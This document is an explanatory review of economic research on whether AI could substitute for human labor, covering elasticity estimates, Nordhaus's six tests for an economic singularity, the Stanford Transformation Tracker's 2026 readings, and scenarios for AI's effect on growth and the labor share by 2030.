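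In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) include labor in their analysis. To build a price index for AI, they related the launch prices of several dozen AI chips to their speed, memory and power use. The price of a given level of quality fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. They then estimated the stock of AI capital by adding each year's investment, adjusted for this index, and subtracting 15.6% a year for depreciation. The stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, which is less than 5% of the value of structures. The investment data are weak because they count money that flows into AI companies, including through mergers, rather than purchases of equipment.

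This series was too short to estimate an elasticity, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used official data on computers and peripherals instead. Their production function combines college-educated labor with other equipment, then combines that composite with AI. The elasticity between AI and the composite is 0.89, so the two are gross complements. This is a different parameter from σ between all capital and all labor. In the same model, the elasticity is 0.24 between college-educated labor and other equipment, and 2.7 between less-educated labor and the bundle of college-educated labor, other equipment and AI.

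Luduvice and Pinheiro resampled the data and obtained a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.95 for the 0.89 estimate. The result is less certain than this interval suggests. The conditions that involve AI cover only 11 usable years, and the interval's upper end is the edge of a range, about 0.95 to 1.05, that the procedure excluded for numerical reasons. However, a separate check found that values above 1 fit the data worse.

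If the elasticity were always 0.89, unlimited AI could raise the output of the skilled bundle by at most 23%, starting from average conditions in the sample and holding skilled labor and other equipment fixed. That estimate may describe computers that need a skilled user fairly well, but it is weak evidence about AI that could do the user's job.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending records from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works, to study direct replacement. His sample was companies that paid for freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. He compared those that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had relied on them little, and tracked their payments to the marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic until late 2025.

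Among companies that had devoted at least 75% of their spending to freelancers, that share fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed companies, while the share going to AI rose by 0.8 points. Stevens reports that these companies spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, although the rounded changes imply about $0.05. Companies that had devoted 50 to 75% to freelancers spent an extra $0.30 on AI for each dollar cut.

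Some of this decline might have happened without AI. A company that spends 75% of its budget on freelancers in one quarter is probably at an unusual peak, and Stevens found that the most exposed group was already behaving differently in late 2021. The data also omit AI from Google and Microsoft and the wages of staff who set up the new tools.

Even a perfect version of this study would not yield an elasticity, because a ratio of $0.03 to $1 shows only that AI was cheap compared with the freelancers it replaced. Estimating σ would require data on how the mix of AI and freelance work responds when their relative price changes. Stevens also cautions that demand for other workers could grow at the same time.

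### Remote and in-person work

Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked what would happen if AI could do all remote work but no physical work. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify job tasks and found that 34% could be done remotely. The effect on GDP depends on the task elasticity between remote and in-person work, for which he considered values from 0.5 to 10. If AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, GDP would roughly double at the low end of that elasticity range and grow more than tenfold at the high end, which he thought more likely.

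The low end comes from studies of how consumers substitute between food and other goods, which Barnett chose as a pessimistic comparison. The high end comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to remote work but GDP fell by only 9.2%. He got 12.9 by fitting a CES function to American data, but he advises readers not to take that figure seriously.

The shift to remote work during the pandemic is poor evidence for a high elasticity. An accountant who works from home is still doing accounting, so the shift did not show that accounting can replace bricklaying. The jobs that moved online were also the ones best suited to remote work, and government spending supported GDP. Barnett accepts that GDP may have held up because many tasks could already be done remotely, but he argues that automating those tasks would then have a large effect.

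He also cites a survey of research on skilled and unskilled labor, whose corrected estimate is about 4. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues find a much lower value in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*. The 729 estimates they examine average 1.9, but after correcting for publication bias and measurement problems, they put the American value at 0.6 to 0.9.

A high elasticity today might not hold after a thousandfold increase in remote work. In a simple example, accounting needs three hours of remote work for every hour in person, construction needs the reverse, and neither can change its mix. Customers regard the two products as perfect substitutes, and four hours of work produce the same value in either industry. If remote work starts at 34% of the total, extra remote workers at first let accounting expand and draw people out of construction, so remote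 and in-person work behave as perfect substitutes. Once remote work has grown about sixfold, construction has disappeared and accounting has no more in-person workers to draw on. Output then stays at 2.6 times its original level, however many remote workers are added.

### Whether past estimates can inform forecasts

If AI changes σ, earlier estimates may be of little use. In the task model, for example, even a perfect estimate would not show that full automation was coming. Piketty argued that σ had already risen over the centuries, as capital shifted from farmland to more versatile forms. Nordhaus sees no reason for σ to be constant, and his estimates are higher after 1965 than before, whether or not they include a trend.

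Oberfield and Raval found the opposite for American manufacturing, where σ fell slightly between 1972 and 2007. Their evidence is stronger on this point, because they estimate σ separately for each period and do not need to assume how technology changed in between. Decades of computerization did not make capital and labor gross substitutes even in manufacturing, where machines were most common.

Raval considers whether robots will raise σ to the level Piketty estimated. He notes that a falling labor share might limit itself, because cheap labor gives companies less reason to invent labor-saving machines. This effect would slow the approach to full automation, but it would be much weaker once machines can do all human work.

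Under Oberfield and Raval's formula, σ for an industry could also rise before then if capital shares varied more across plants. In the earlier example, it passes 1 when χ reaches 0.17, even though σ within each plant is still 0.4. With an average capital share of one third, this would happen if the standard deviation of capital shares across plants rose from about 11 to 19 percentage points. Companies that run almost entirely on AI and compete with labor-intensive rivals could produce such a spread. Something similar may already exist in India, where factories differ so much in how they produce that Raval's estimate for manufacturing is 1.1.

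Economists could detect such a rise by repeating the plant-level estimates every few years. The rise might not last, because once the AI-based companies had displaced their rivals, the differences between companies would shrink and σ would fall back toward its value within each company.

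## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity, and what they show now

Even without a reliable estimate of σ, economists can look for the changes that a σ above 1 would cause. Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily. His threshold was 20% annual growth, which would double output in less than four years. He used a capital share of 80% as a second marker because his simulation reaches both at about the same time.

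### The six tests

Nordhaus gave these results in his 2017 draft:

| Prediction | American data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ is above 1 | Non-farm business, 1948–2014 | 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital share rises toward 100% | All income except labor compensation, 1948–2015 | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
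| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Private capital, adjusted for quality, 1960–2012 | The ratio fell by 0.2 to 1.2% a year | Negative |
| Information capital rises toward 100% of all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Up from 4.6% to 10.1% | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | No general acceleration | Negative |

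In the published 2021 article, Nordhaus keeps the six tests and the conclusion that the singularity is not near, and calls that conclusion tentative. Several data files he released with the article have the same names as the draft's sources.

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain. Nordhaus considered its growth the most important prediction, but he thought it was weak evidence of the cause, since any major invention could raise it.

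He extended the capital share's trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He thought the measured rise was probably an upper bound, because the data include depreciation, housing and some self-employment earnings in capital income.

Information capital means information-processing equipment plus intellectual property such as software and research. Intellectual property accounts for all of the increase in their combined share of the capital stock since 1990, as equipment fell from 4.5% that year to 3.7% in 2012. If the combined share kept compounding at its average rate since 1960, it would take nearly 140 years to reach 80%.

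The sixth test responds to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If statisticians underestimate how much airlines' computers have improved, airlines will appear to produce more from the same inputs, and the missed progress will show up in their productivity figures. Nordhaus found exceptional productivity growth in only one industry, computers and electronics, at 7.6% a year. Air transport came next at 2.7%.

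This test can't detect improvements in what consumers buy directly. Nordhaus put consumers' purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of GDP and supposed that statisticians missed 10 percentage points of productivity growth a year in those products. This would hide 0.25 points of national productivity growth, not the 0.025 he calculated. That is a quarter of the measured rate for 2000–2014, but still far too little to suggest a singularity.

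Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending toward fast-improving goods, which would raise growth without making it explosive. He compared price changes with spending changes in up to 90 categories of American consumption since 1929. On average, goods that became relatively cheaper took a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories together gained share as their prices fell, but the pattern was not consistent among them. After 1990 the relationship across all goods reversed, though not by a statistically significant amount.

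### What slow trends can miss

Straight-line projections underestimate the pace of change even in Nordhaus's own model. In the example economy used earlier, with σ at 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, the capital share rises from 33% to 43% over 15 years, and output growth rises from 4.4% to 6.5%.

| | Straight-line projection from year 15 | Actual time in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share reaches 80% | 55 more years | 40 more years |
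| Growth reaches 20% | 97 more years | 35 more years |

The capital share is therefore a better early sign than growth itself. A correction of this size would bring Nordhaus's date of 2100 forward by a few decades, but the singularity would still be a long way off.

A sudden change in technology would matter much more. Responding to Nordhaus's paper, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that if AI starts to improve itself only after crossing some threshold, economic data from before then will show no sign of it. The task model partly supports this objection, because σ in that model stays below 1 until machines can do every task. But companies would still have to build the machines, and an investment boom that large would be hard to miss.

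Trammell and Korinek point out that a takeoff led by automated research would give little warning. Research employs a small fraction of the workforce, so machines could take it over with hardly any effect on the national capital share.

In a blog post titled *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that the data contradict Nordhaus's model but noted that many others are possible. He asked for another simple model that fits the data better. Jones and Tonetti's model is one candidate, since its growth can explode even though tasks are gross complements. It fits slow growth in the past, and most of Nordhaus's tests would have been negative in such an economy too.

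### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Transformation Tracker, a successor to Nordhaus's scoreboard, in June 2026. Trammell is on the research team. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) gives the method and the readings.

The team kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. They dropped σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and hidden productivity growth because nobody publishes regular estimates of it. They dropped the capital-output ratio because they were unsure which way it should move. It may rise at first if some kinds of capital multiply before automation raises output much, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more and more.

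Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise because he counted one machine of double the quality as two machines. In the example economy, capital measured his way at first grows about 9% a year faster than output. This difference in growth rates then narrows and the ratio eventually levels off, so even in his own model the ratio rises steeply but doesn't accelerate. Without the quality adjustment, capital falls from three times annual output to about the same as annual output by year 55. Official statistics adjust only partly for quality, so both predictions are hard to test.

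The tracker has 12 indicators, all for the United States. These were the readings on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral |
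| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of transformation overall. In May, seven of its indicators had been neutral, three mild and two strong.

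To classify an indicator, the team fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for deviations that persist from one period to the next. They then simulate the values the indicator might have taken after 2019 if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level. If the indicator's average over the latest year is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, it counts as mild evidence of transformation, and at or above the 95th percentile it counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation.

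The comparison is with 2010, so an old trend can be rated strong simply because it has continued. Both strong indicators are old trends. Nordhaus had already found the capital share rising before 2015, long before generative AI, and Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing shows that technology can raise that share while σ is well below 1.

If nothing had changed since 2010, about one indicator in five, or two to three of the 12, would still reach the mild or strong category by chance. Six did so in July, but several of the indicators overlap, and old trends account for part of the excess.

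Interest rates could give earlier warning than most other indicators, because they depend on expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they earn a high return. Nordhaus wrote in his draft that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but in his model the return on capital keeps rising. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing.

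Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to recent productivity growth. In March, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) argued that a large upward revision to the data showed signs of gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. It also finds that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, which makes this explanation more plausible. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise reported limited signs of broad transformation in output and labor market data.

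National totals can hide changes in smaller groups. Using payroll data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that since the release of ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. This age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. Other researchers attribute similar patterns to remote work or to trends that began before ChatGPT.

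### Measuring how far machines make machines

The national capital share is a poor measure of how far machines can make machines on their own, because chip factories could become almost fully automatic while most people still worked in hospitals and restaurants. The network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counted across the product's whole supply chain.

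Suppose a computer maker receives $1, pays 20 cents to its workers, keeps 30 cents for the owners of its capital and spends 50 cents on parts. If 60% of the money spent on parts eventually goes to capital, the network-adjusted share for computers is 30 + 30 = 60 cents, or 60%. In general, the share N for product i is

Nᵢ = kᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ

where kᵢ is the capital income earned directly from each dollar of sales, and aᵢⱼ is the amount spent on inputs from industry j. Because suppliers buy from one another, economists have to solve these equations for all industries together.

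At 100%, none of the price pays for human work at any stage. An industry at that level could expand without more workers if it also made its own equipment. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. These figures are stronger evidence against an approaching takeoff than the rising national capital share is in favor of one.

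Unusually high profits on scarce chips would raise the measure even if nobody automated anything. It could also miss early automation if competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers, or if the remaining workers became scarce and well paid.

### What to expect by 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give an idea of how much these indicators might move in the next few years. In their model AI takes over or assists with cognitive work but not physical work, and the task elasticity is 0.5. They do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios:

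- With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.
- With substantial change, GDP is 8.3% higher. The median answers in a survey of 10,980 American adults imply a similar result.
- With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher and annual growth reaches 15%. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

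The labor share falls in all three scenarios. In the extreme one, the capital share rises by 3 to 4 percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus extrapolated. But in 2030 growth is still below his 20% threshold, and the capital share is still well below 80%.

Such a fall in the labor share would not show that σ had risen above 1, because tasks are gross complements in this model. Labor's share falls because AI takes over tasks and because companies cannot build capital fast enough to meet the new demand, which raises the return on capital. If automation then paused, further investment would shift income back toward workers. In the extreme scenario, wages by 2030 are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would be without AI, and 34% higher in all others.

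The model probably understates the upper end of the range. It leaves out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. Faster innovation raises labor productivity by less than 1% in every scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks.

Modest change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth. Substantial change would probably show up in the productivity data, and extreme change would be obvious in both growth and the labor share. But the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the tracker's readings for 2026 are compatible with any of them.
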